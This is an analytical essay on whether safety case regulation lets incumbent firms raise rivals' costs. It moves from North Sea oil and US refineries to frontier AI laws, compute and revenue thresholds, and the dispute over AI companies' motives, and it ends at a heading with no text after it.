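George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. Many economists had previously seen regulation as a government attempt to correct market failures. An industry might ask for subsidies, price controls, restrictions on substitute products, or control over who may enter. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

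Firms can win favourable rules because a few firms each gain a lot while many customers each lose a little. If a rule costs ten million customers £2 a year each and gives four firms £5 million each, each firm can afford a lobbyist, and hardly any customer will notice the £2. Economists call the result regulatory capture, where regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

Unlike the airline board, which refused entrants, a safety case regime admits any firm that can satisfy the regulator, and incumbents have to pay for safety cases too. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why incumbents might still want such a rule. A large firm that tries to drive out a competitor by cutting prices loses money on everything it sells in the meantime. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, it may gain straight away, even if its own costs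 also rise. Oliver Williamson had analysed a possible case in 1968, an agreement on high wages between large American coal companies and the miners' union. The large companies had machines, so the wages hurt them less than they hurt small mines that relied on labour.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, then an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, explains how such rules win public support. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also suited the bootleggers. After Piper Alpha, bereaved families and trade unions had obvious moral reasons to want stricter regulation, but we can't infer from their sincerity whether any oil company was hoping to profit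 from it.

### A rival that leaves

Suppose three firms sell the same product in a market like those in the free-entry model, with a − c = 12 and b = 1. Each earns 9 a year before fixed costs. Two are incumbents with yearly fixed costs of 5, and the third is a newer firm with yearly fixed costs of 8. A safety rule then adds 2 to each firm's fixed costs.

| | Each incumbent's profit | Newer firm's profit | Price minus unit cost |
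|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| After the rule, if all three stay | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| After the newer firm leaves | 9 | 0 | 4 |

The newer firm can't cover its costs and leaves. The two incumbents now earn 16 each before fixed costs, so even after paying 2 more for compliance, each makes 5 more in profit. The rule costs every firm the same amount, and it removes the newer firm only because that firm had less profit to spare.

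Incumbents risk a loss by supporting the rule. If the newer firm's fixed costs had been 6 instead of 8, it would still have made a profit of 1 under the rule and stayed in the market, and each incumbent would have lost 2. With a possible gain of 5 and a possible loss of 2, an incumbent can expect to benefit on average only if it thinks the chance of the rival leaving is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

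In Salop and Scheffman's argument, a firm can gain even if its rival stays in the market. If only two firms shared this market, and a rule raised one firm's cost per unit by 2 and its rival's by 5, the first firm's profit before fixed costs would rise from 16 to almost 19, because the rival would produce less and the price would go up. In this model, the first firm gains whenever its unit cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's.

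A safety case is mostly a fixed cost, and a fixed cost doesn't change how much a firm produces while it remains in the market. Incumbents therefore gain from it only if it makes a rival leave or stops one from entering. In the North Sea, where a safety case cost pennies a barrel and oil prices depended on the world market, a company would have had little reason to support the regime as a way of excluding rivals.

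### Bartel and Thomas on American factories

In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested whether safety and pollution rules had benefited some firms in this way. They examined American manufacturing in the 1970s, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency were both new. They distinguished a rule's direct effect, the cost of complying, from its indirect effect, the advantage a firm gains when the rule costs its competitors more.

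The indirect effect can arise because inspectors are stricter with some firms than with others, or even when they treat all firms alike, for example through economies of scale in compliance. Bartel and Thomas looked at wages as well as profits, since a strong union can claim part of any extra profit for its members. They concluded that the rules had favoured large, unionised firms in the north of the country over small, non-union firms in the south and west, and that the indirect gains could outweigh the direct costs.

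The result supports the idea that incumbents can profit from safety rules, but it doesn't show that incumbents asked for those rules. It is also in some tension with Becker and colleagues' later finding that small plants spent relatively less on pollution control. OSHA's early rules were largely prescriptive, so if they did favour large firms, replacing a safety case regime with prescriptive rules wouldn't necessarily help small ones.

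Peter Pashigian came closer to measuring motives in 1985 by studying congressional votes on a policy that restricted new pollution where the air was still clean. The policy made it harder for industry to move to the South and West. Support came disproportionately from representatives of northern cities, which stood to lose factories, even though the policy did nothing to clean their air. No comparable vote exists for British safety cases, so the evidence about motives there comes mainly from what managers said.

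### What British managers said in 1995

The Aberdeen University researchers who worked on HSE's 1995 evaluation also interviewed 78 managers, at the companies in their cost survey and at four contractors. The managers overwhelmingly agreed that the regulations had improved the industry's approach to safety. Only one of the 21 duty holders, a drilling company, had a negative attitude. It thought the regulations dealt with the dangers of production platforms and were unsuitable for drilling.

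The interviews were a poor way to detect a wish to exclude competitors. None of the study's five research questions concerned competition, and a manager with that motive was unlikely to volunteer it to researchers working for the regulator. Safety managers were also the largest group interviewed, at 25 of the 78, and the regime had probably made their jobs more important.

A few managers mentioned a competitive advantage, and the researchers described them as a minority "confined to the largest oil and gas companies". These managers meant an advantage in other countries, where a company might impress a government with the way it managed safety, not an advantage from keeping small firms out of British waters. Other managers said that competitive pressure limited how much of the approach they could use abroad, so they evidently saw it as a cost that rivals there could avoid.

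Even so, 15 of the 16 oil and gas companies said the British regulations had benefited their foreign operations, and three large ones applied a safety case approach worldwide. Adopting a practice voluntarily imposes no cost on competitors, so the worldwide adoption is some of the best evidence that at least a few large companies valued safety cases for reasons other than keeping competitors out.

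Managers complained about the bureaucracy, and only a minority thought the changes in safety management had made their operations more efficient. Their most common fear was a return to prescriptive regulation. They worried mostly about the new fire and explosion regulations and the accompanying code of practice, and one manager said such additions threatened to dilute the safety case. Firms that wanted the highest possible barrier to entry would presumably have welcomed the paperwork and the extra rules.

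### An industry that helped design the rules

Support was just as strong a generation later. When HSE collected evidence for its 2020 review, 20 of the 21 duty-holder respondents who answered the question agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. The exception, from a large production operator, said the whole management system controlled them, "not just one safety case that few people read". Twelve of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors also agreed. Offshore workers have no obvious reason to want fewer employers, so the safety representatives' agreement makes it more plausible that managers supported safety cases partly for safety reasons.

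HSE noted that the industry had "helped design and implement" the safety case system. This doesn't show what the firms were trying to achieve. Critics could reasonably see it as a sign of capture, but an agency that knew less about platforms than their operators did would have needed the operators' help to write workable rules.

The way HSE judged the burden is more troubling. It found no opportunities to reduce costs for business. Its reasons included that the industry was broadly happy with the regime and that European law left Britain little room to change the rules. HSE had contacted the firms through their trade associations, whose members were already in business and had already paid for their safety cases. In 1995 it had also described a permanent forum in which its officials and industry representatives discussed problems with the regime. A company still deciding whether to enter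 the North Sea is unlikely to have taken part. This kind of consultation can lead to rules that suit incumbents even if nobody is trying to exclude a rival.

One complaint in the 2019 survey is a better test of whether large firms wanted the rules to keep out competitors. The corporate major accident prevention policy cost a company about the same whether it had one platform or twenty, so a large firm that wanted to burden small rivals should have liked it. But respondents named it as the main disadvantage of the new rules, and many duty holders said it added little to the British system. HSE didn't separate these answers by company size, but most of its respondents worked for large organisations.

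The industry had also fought over the form of the European law behind those rules. In 2011 the European Commission proposed a regulation, which would have applied directly and displaced much of the British regime. The operators' association, Oil & Gas UK, wanted a directive, which would let Britain amend its existing law and keep a system the association's members knew. The EU eventually adopted a directive. The choice had little to do with rivals' costs, because both versions would have extended something like the British system to competitors elsewhere in Europe.

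### After Deepwater Horizon

The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 people and caused a vast oil spill from BP's Macondo well. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster advocated safety cases for American offshore oil, according to *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (Hopkins, 2013), a paper for the US Chemical Safety Board.

The US government never adopted a safety case regime for offshore drilling. Instead, in October 2010 it made safety and environmental management systems compulsory, using a voluntary code written by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. Under this rule, operators must analyse their hazards, but they can start work without the regulator accepting the analysis. BP had opposed an earlier version of the rule in 2009, saying that voluntary programmes were working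 well. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the industry preferred to build on the API code, and in 2011 API set up a centre to promote it.

Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who supports safety cases, argued that moving to a safety case regime would cost careful operators almost nothing, because they would already be doing the analysis properly and would pay little more than their share of the regulator's extra costs. Operators that had been cutting corners would pay much more, because a competent regulator would now check their work.

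If Hopkins was right, safety cases offered large, careful companies a good way to raise their rivals' costs. These companies did not campaign for a safety case regime, which suggests that they were not trying to do this, or that they expected compliance to cost more than Hopkins thought. Waiting for the regulator to accept a safety case could have been expensive even for a company with no safety failings to hide.

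### The Richmond refinery fire

The American industry explained its objections in detail when the Chemical Safety Board tried to introduce safety cases onshore. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents and makes recommendations but can't make rules. On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the fire sent more than 15,000 people to local hospitals.

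A 1992 process safety management standard already required American refineries to analyse their hazards, but not to obtain a regulator's acceptance. In December 2013, staff of the US Chemical Safety Board proposed that California adopt a safety case regime instead. According to the Board's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area*, companies would become responsible for continually reducing the risk of major accidents. Inspectors with as much technical training as the companies' own staff would review and enforce their safety cases.

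Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations* (2014) reports that the Board's three members met in Richmond on 15 January 2014 to vote on the proposal. The chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, wanted to accept the report. Mark Griffon moved to postpone the decision and give the staff 120 days to answer questions about how well safety cases worked. Beth Rosenberg supported the motion, which passed by two votes to one. The vote delayed the decision by four months, as East Bay Express' *Feds Delay Safety Overhaul for Oil Refineries, Including Chevron’s Richmond Facility* pointed out, though many newspapers called it a rejection.

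API and the Western States Petroleum Association (WSPA), which represents oil companies in six western states, spoke against the proposal. Their comments closely matched Chevron's written submission. Chevron was then operating platforms in the British North Sea, so it had years of experience with safety cases and presumably knew what they cost.

Others besides the oil companies opposed the plan, so the delay cannot be attributed to the industry alone. Rogers (2014) reported in the *Contra Costa Times* that labour representatives feared the plan would divert effort from more practical reforms, such as higher fines. John Bresland, a former chairman of the Board, questioned the evidence. George Miller, the local congressman, wanted stronger enforcement by the county and the state. According to an insider's account published by Truthout, half the issues in Griffon's motion came straight from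 Miller's letter.

### What the trade associations argued

Two weeks after the vote, the Board published a draft report on a 2010 explosion that killed seven workers at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The draft recommended that the state add safety case principles to its existing rules. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Public Comments CSB’s Draft Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* collects the replies, including the industry's objections.

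WSPA and American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), the refiners' national association, called the existing standard consistent and well understood. They said changing it would add complexity and uncertainty without demonstrated benefit, and might increase risk by creating conflicting priorities. AFPM wanted the government to make use of the industry's "substantial investment and commitment to the existing regulatory regime". The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, said its members already met the Board's goals through the existing standard and a voluntary programme. None of the three argued that safety cases would be especially hard on small firms.

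The associations also said that nobody had shown safety cases to be more effective. The Board itself acknowledged in its draft on the Richmond fire that there had been few objective studies. But Hopkins had explained a month before the vote that such proof was almost impossible to get. Major accidents are too rare to show a reliable trend. In 2006, researchers who examined Britain's equivalent rules for hazardous sites on land found no direct evidence of lower risk and said they wouldn't have expected any. The rarity of major accidents would also make it hard to prove that the existing American standard prevented disasters, but the associations didn't ask for that proof.

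In November 2014, the US Chemical Safety Board unanimously approved a final report on the regulation of Chevron's Richmond refinery. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB releases final report on Chevron Richmond refinery fire* said the report repeated the call for a safety case regime. But the Board's own announcement, *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014), said the report asked California to enhance its existing process safety rules, which was much closer to what the trade associations had recommended.

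California issued stronger rules in 2017, after meetings with industry and labour experts. WSPA took part and then sued the state over the rules, according to Communities for a Better Environment (2025), an environmental group that campaigns for people living near refineries. The association had earlier argued that California should improve its existing rules instead of introducing safety cases. It therefore seems to oppose costly regulation in general, whereas critics say incumbents want such regulation.

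But refining is a weak test of the exclusion theory. The last large new refinery in the United States had opened in the 1970s, so the companies had hardly any entrants to fear. They might still have gained if the cost of safety cases had closed some smaller refineries, but they showed no sign of wanting to bring that about.

### Four reasons to support a safety case regime

A firm may support safety cases because it thinks they prevent accidents. It may be acting in its own interest, because one company's accident can harm the whole industry. The drilling moratorium after the Macondo oil spill stopped work by firms that had nothing to do with the spill, and Hopkins cites estimates that it cost billions of dollars and eliminated tens of thousands of jobs.

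A firm may also want predictable rules so it can plan for a platform that will operate for 25 years. It may prefer safety cases because the likely alternative is a prescriptive list, or it may hope the cost will exclude rivals. A single firm can have several of these motives, but each would lead it to behave differently in some situations.

| Main reason for support | Using safety cases where no law requires them | Making them cheaper for small firms without lowering the safety standard | Replacing them with a lighter goal-based rule |
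|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Would do so | Would support it | Would oppose it if risk rose |
| Predictability | Might, to keep one system everywhere | Would not mind | Would oppose a sudden change |
| Avoiding prescriptive rules | No reason to | Would not mind | Would support it |
| Excluding rivals | No reason to | Would oppose it | Would oppose it |

The wish for predictability explains more of the record than any other motive. Firms in each country defended the system they had already paid to comply with, which was safety cases in Britain and the process safety standard in the United States. The wish to avoid prescriptive rules also fits the record. Cullen's proposals freed British operators from government lists, while American refiners already had considerable freedom, and the main change for them would have been a regulator with the power to refuse them permission. The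 three large companies that used safety cases worldwide seem to have thought the cases improved safety. The British surveys and the American submissions contain no direct sign of a wish to exclude rivals, though firms with that aim would have had good reason to hide it.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

An established firm's opposition to relief for small firms would be evidence that it was protecting itself from competition only if the relief left safety unchanged. A company that fears another moratorium has an honest reason to oppose letting small operators drill without a safety case. It has much less reason to object if the regulator publishes model safety cases, shares test data or charges small firms lower fees. These measures reduce a newcomer's costs without increasing the danger, so an established firm that opposed them would find it hard to deny that it was protecting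 itself.

HSE may already hold useful evidence of this kind in the replies to its 2025 consultation on extending safety cases to offshore hydrogen and carbon storage. The firms affected included both established oil companies and potential newcomers. The oil companies' replies would support the critics if they asked HSE to reject cheaper procedures for small pilot plants, and would count against the critics if they asked for simpler procedures for everyone.

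Private documents would be better evidence than public replies, because a trade association has an incentive to talk about safety in public. Minutes of its meetings, or a company's forecast of which competitors a rule would affect, could show whether excluding competitors was one of the aims. Exclusion would also be a more likely explanation if large firms lobbied for a rule and small firms with similar safety records lobbied against it.

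Share prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on what firms say. If investors expect a rule to protect incumbents, those companies' shares should rise when the government announces it. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick reported in 1982 that this had happened to American textile companies when OSHA limited cotton dust in factories. John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks re-examined the episode in 1986 and disputed the finding. The method would work even less well for the North Sea, because the largest operators there earned most of their money elsewhere, and investors had two years after Piper Alpha to guess what Cullen would recommend.

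## Safety cases and competition among AI developers

Critics accuse the companies that build the most capable AI models of supporting safety rules to keep competitors out, much as they accuse British oil companies. But AI companies don't yet work under a safety case regime. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on advanced AI, and none requires developers to have a regulator accept a safety case before they release a model. Researchers have proposed such a system, and some duties now in force resemble parts of a safety case.

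### The 2024 proposal

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, make a safety case before major decisions such as releasing a model. In one sketched example, the developer claims that the chance of its system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million a year. The developer supports this by arguing that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such harm. Experts decide which abilities would be dangerous, the developer tests for them, and outsiders look for what the tests missed.

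The example allows a margin for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for some extra training. Once the developer uses up that margin, it has to prepare a new case. An AI safety case therefore covers one system, as an offshore case covers one platform. But a platform lasts 25 years, while a leading AI model may last a few months. A company that releases several models a year would need several cases, although it could reuse much of the work.

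A more capable model would need a different argument, either that its safeguards work or that it won't use its abilities to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably. The first developer to need such an argument would have to pay for the research as well as the paperwork, and its competitors could copy the argument if the regulator published it.

Buhl and colleagues divided the cost of a safety case into documentation and risk management. Every developer has to cover documentation, though templates and shared standards can reduce the cost. Risk management adds costs only for developers that don't already manage their risks to a high standard. Sixteen companies had by then promised to publish safety frameworks, their general policies for managing the risks of their models. Those that kept the promise would have less risk management to add than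 a newcomer starting from nothing.

Buhl and colleagues accepted that specific rules are often cheaper for developers to follow, but thought safety cases suited frontier AI partly because few companies would need them and those companies could afford them. Critics can respond that a system designed for a few rich companies may help keep their number small. Buhl and colleagues left open whether frontier development would stay so concentrated.

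### What the laws require

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

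The framework resembles the part of an offshore safety case that describes the management system. A large developer also has to summarise its risk assessment when it releases a new model, but it doesn't have to prove that the model is safe enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

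New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follow the same pattern. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a first in the United States. The audits begin in January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

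The closest thing to a safety case is in the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it sends the EU's AI Office a report on each high-risk model, justifying the conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. The developer doesn't need the office's agreement before releasing the model.

In all four systems, whether a model is covered depends on the computing power used to train it, measured in arithmetic operations. The table follows *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

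| Law | Training operations that trigger the main duties | Revenue that triggers them | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year | Annual audit from 2028 |
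| EU AI Act and code | 10²⁵, or if the AI Office designates the model | None | Required by the code, with exceptions |

The exceptions in the EU code could help newcomers. A developer may skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one that is already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The first exception should suit a firm that follows the leaders, provided it knows enough about their models to make the comparison.

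The US government came closer to an approval regime in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order that would require developers to prove such models safe before releasing them. The order issued in June only set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access.

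Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release. If Congress made the tests compulsory, these five companies would already know the testers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the state Senate, would have made such agreements more valuable. It would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a suitable federal agreement would have counted as having published both. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked California's governor for similar treatment under state safety law.

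### Compliance beside the cost of training

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it costs to comply with these AI laws, but training costs are easier to find. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the cost of training a model at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. If cost is proportional to the number of operations, training a model at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ cost about $10 million.

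The table compares these figures with two hypothetical compliance costs. The smaller might cover two or three staff and some legal advice. The larger might cover 20 specialists at $400,000 each and $2 million of outside testing, which is probably closer to what a full safety case would need.

| Training operations | Computing cost at 2023 prices | $1 million compliance bill | $10 million compliance bill |
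|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | $10 million | 10% | 100% |
| 10²⁶ (American threshold) | $100 million | 1% | 10% |
| 10²⁷ | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

Computing has become cheaper since 2023, so the percentages would be higher now. But developers also pay for researchers and failed experiments, so compliance is a smaller share of their total spending. For a company above the American revenue threshold, even the larger compliance bill is less than 2 per cent of revenue.

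A fixed cost of that size wouldn't change the market much. The free-entry formula implies that if a duty raised every developer's total fixed cost by 10 per cent, a market with just enough room for nine developers would have room for eight. The EU threshold is more worrying, because it can apply the heaviest duties to a company with a $10 million model and no revenue.

Having to wait for approval could cost a developer far more than the paperwork. Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $400 million, after running costs, in the year before a better one replaces it. If the regulator takes three months to accept the safety case and the replacement still arrives on time, the developer loses about $100 million. As with reactors, the wait would be hardest on a newcomer with no other income.

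### Firms below the thresholds

SB 53 doesn't cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer above that level with revenue of $500 million or less has lighter duties, mainly to publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. A start-up could therefore raise billions of dollars, train one of the world's largest models and still avoid most of the law until its revenue passed $500 million.

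California's AI safety law imposes costs on incumbents that new firms don't bear, the opposite of the usual exemption for existing firms. It therefore creates no barrier to entry by Stigler's test, which counts only costs that new firms bear and incumbents don't. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the main duties cover five to eight companies. CSIS found that a public database listed only three models above the threshold in May 2026, all made by xAI or OpenAI, but developers often keep their training figures secret.

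The European rules are harder on small developers than the American ones. Developers need technical documentation and a copyright policy for a model trained with more than 10²³ operations. At 10²⁵, they must also meet requirements for risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. CSIS counted about 15 models between the EU's upper threshold and the American one, whose developers could face all the European requirements but not the main American ones.

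Earlier American bills also covered cheaper models. A draft of the RAISE Act covered models that cost at least $5 million to make by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Legislators were probably thinking of DeepSeek's R1, a powerful and apparently cheap Chinese model. They dropped the provision, but a Michigan bill would still cover a $5 million model if its developer had spent $100 million on models in the previous year.

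Cheap, powerful models are a problem for any exemption based on size. Exempting a small firm whose model is as dangerous as a large firm's helps competition but reduces safety. The EU lets its AI Office designate such a model individually instead of lowering the threshold for everyone. This is more precise, but it leaves small developers less certain about which rules will apply.

### Firms about to cross

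Brookings reports a worry that companies will train models just below the computing threshold, or restructure to stay under $500 million in revenue. Restructuring would be difficult because the laws also count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control. A developer therefore can't get under the limit by moving its sales into a subsidiary.

A developer would rarely gain by slowing its growth to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. If compliance costs $5 million a year and the developer keeps 20 per cent of any extra revenue as profit, $25 million of extra revenue covers the cost. Only a company expecting to finish the year with revenue between $500 million and $525 million would gain by staying below the threshold. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows through that range in less than four weeks. It also has some time to prepare, because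 the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue.

The computing threshold is easier to avoid, because a company could stop at 95 per cent of it and lose little performance. A start-up with low revenue has no strong reason to do this, since crossing the threshold brings only the lighter duties. A large software company that has been training smaller models would take on all the main duties at once if it crossed, but it can afford to comply.

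More companies will cross the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could instead base the rules on the company, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed, partly because a limit defined by a model's features can quickly go out of date. A threshold based on total spending on AI research would exempt small firms whatever they built. It would also cover a well-funded start-up that hasn't sold anything yet, which SB 53's revenue test largely exempts.

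*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), another Carnegie report, treats which companies to cover as a decision California still has to make when it implements the law. That decision could affect future entrants more than any of the current duties.

### Developers who modify other firms' models

Most new AI companies adapt another developer's large model rather than train their own from scratch, for example by training it further on medical records or connecting it to software tools. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether governments should regulate these "downstream" developers. Adapting a model can increase its dangerous abilities or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident, so rules that cover only the original developer may not address these risks.

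Williams and colleagues warn that regulating downstream developers directly could increase market concentration, because some small firms might leave the market or never enter. A downstream developer may also lack the information to make a good safety argument, because it doesn't know how the original developer trained the model.

They also expect a shortage of people qualified to prepare safety cases if many more firms need them. Suppose eight large developers each release three models a year, and each safety case takes four specialist-years. They would need 96 specialists. If 500 downstream developers each needed half a specialist-year annually, total demand would rise to 346. The large companies could outbid the small ones for staff, and the regulator would have less time to examine each case.

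One solution is to let a downstream developer rely on the original safety case and show only that its changes stay within the limits that case allows. This would cost much less than a new case, and the original developer could set those limits wide enough to cover common changes. If the limit were 10 per cent of the original computing power, a firm adapting a $100 million model could spend about $10 million on further training, more than most start-ups would want to spend.

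This would give the original developer power over its customers. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer responsible for later modifications may ban them or monitor its customers closely, and that this could entrench its position. Unlike Railtrack, which didn't compete with the train operators whose safety cases it accepted, AI developers sell products that compete with their customers'. If a developer refused to let a start-up adapt its model for biology, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was trying to prevent the creation of a weapon or to avoid competition.

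Williams and colleagues recommend regulating the original developers first, issuing voluntary guidance, and adding duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Current law mostly follows this approach. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. SB 53 is less clear. It counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later modifications, so a firm that adapts a very large model might qualify as a frontier developer, though it would have only the lighter duties if its revenue is low.

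### Open-weight developers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can run and change a copy. Start-ups can build on such a model without the developer's permission. Open-weight models therefore reduce the power that a safety case regime would give to developers of closed models.

Open-weight models are harder to defend in a safety case than closed models. Their developers can't monitor users or cut off those who misuse the model, and users can remove its safeguards. A developer can still argue that an open-weight model lacks dangerous abilities, but once a model has those abilities, the argument from safeguards becomes very weak. A strict regime could therefore prevent the release of the most capable open-weight models even if safety cases cost nothing to produce.

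Current American laws don't go that far. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 omits that requirement, along with annual audits and several other strict duties.

The debate over open weights raised questions about the leading AI companies' motives in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese AI models. The chipmaker Nvidia organised a letter defending open-weight models. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, reported that OpenAI and Google signed it only after their absence attracted attention, and that Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argued that the restrictions it did want would remove what made the models useful.

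Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so restrictions on such models would hurt its competitors more. But it would have the same commercial interest if the danger were real. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American companies issued their warnings as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial advantage. More capable models are both more dangerous and more competitive, so the timing is consistent with either commercial motives or real concern about the danger.

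### The dispute over motives

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 the month before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported the bill's exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue and had proposed an early version of it. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

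SB 53's exemption for smaller developers is good evidence against the charge that Anthropic wanted the bill to keep start-ups out, since a company with that aim would have opposed the exemption. Anthropic's own proposal for a transparency law also covered only the largest developers. Anthropic could still have wanted to slow competitors of similar size, but they can all afford the current duties.

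AI companies did not write SB 53 by themselves. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, none of them an AI developer. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the law as the end of a years-long lobbying battle.

For much of that debate, large AI companies argued for weaker rules. OpenAI had called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, which could have kept entrants out. But when California considered SB 1047 the following year, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

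According to CSIS, industry opposition also helped remove mandatory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act. SB 53 lost a similar requirement before it passed. In Europe, companies complained that the code's evaluation requirement went beyond the AI Act. Outside evaluation requires scarce experts and its cost is largely fixed, so companies trying to burden small rivals had a reason to support it.

CSIS found that the bills that became law were modest and resembled what leading companies already did. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. If there was regulatory capture, it seems to have made compliance cheap for incumbents without making it expensive for entrants, most of whom are exempt.

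Politicians have accused the AI industry of regulatory capture for blocking rules as well as for promoting them. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president had failed to pass something similar because many were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In October, KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that start-up founders and investors were pleased with Washington's hands-off approach. Most would have been exempt from laws like California's, but they may have expected to grow or feared that later laws would cover them.

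### Slowing down together

The dispute changed in September 2026, when the leading companies began to discuss the pace of AI development. Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, and nine days later OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics, including Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI developer Cohere, saw both as partly an attempt to entrench the incumbents. Cohere competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so Gomez also has an interest in the argument.

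The companies also wanted legal permission to cooperate. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill in July that would let AI companies share information about threats. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative website, included the accusation that the companies wanted antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel".

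On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported that month. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for an antitrust waiver.

An agreement to slow down could harm customers, but it would affect entrants differently from a compliance cost. If four leading companies delayed their next models by a year and nobody else did, their smaller competitors would have a year to catch up. The leaders would protect their position only if the limit also applied to companies behind them, or if they wrote technical standards that only they could meet. The effect of these proposals on entrants therefore depends on whom they bind. A limit only on models more capable than any now on sale would leave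 followers free to catch up, while requiring a licence for every large training run could stop them.

### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

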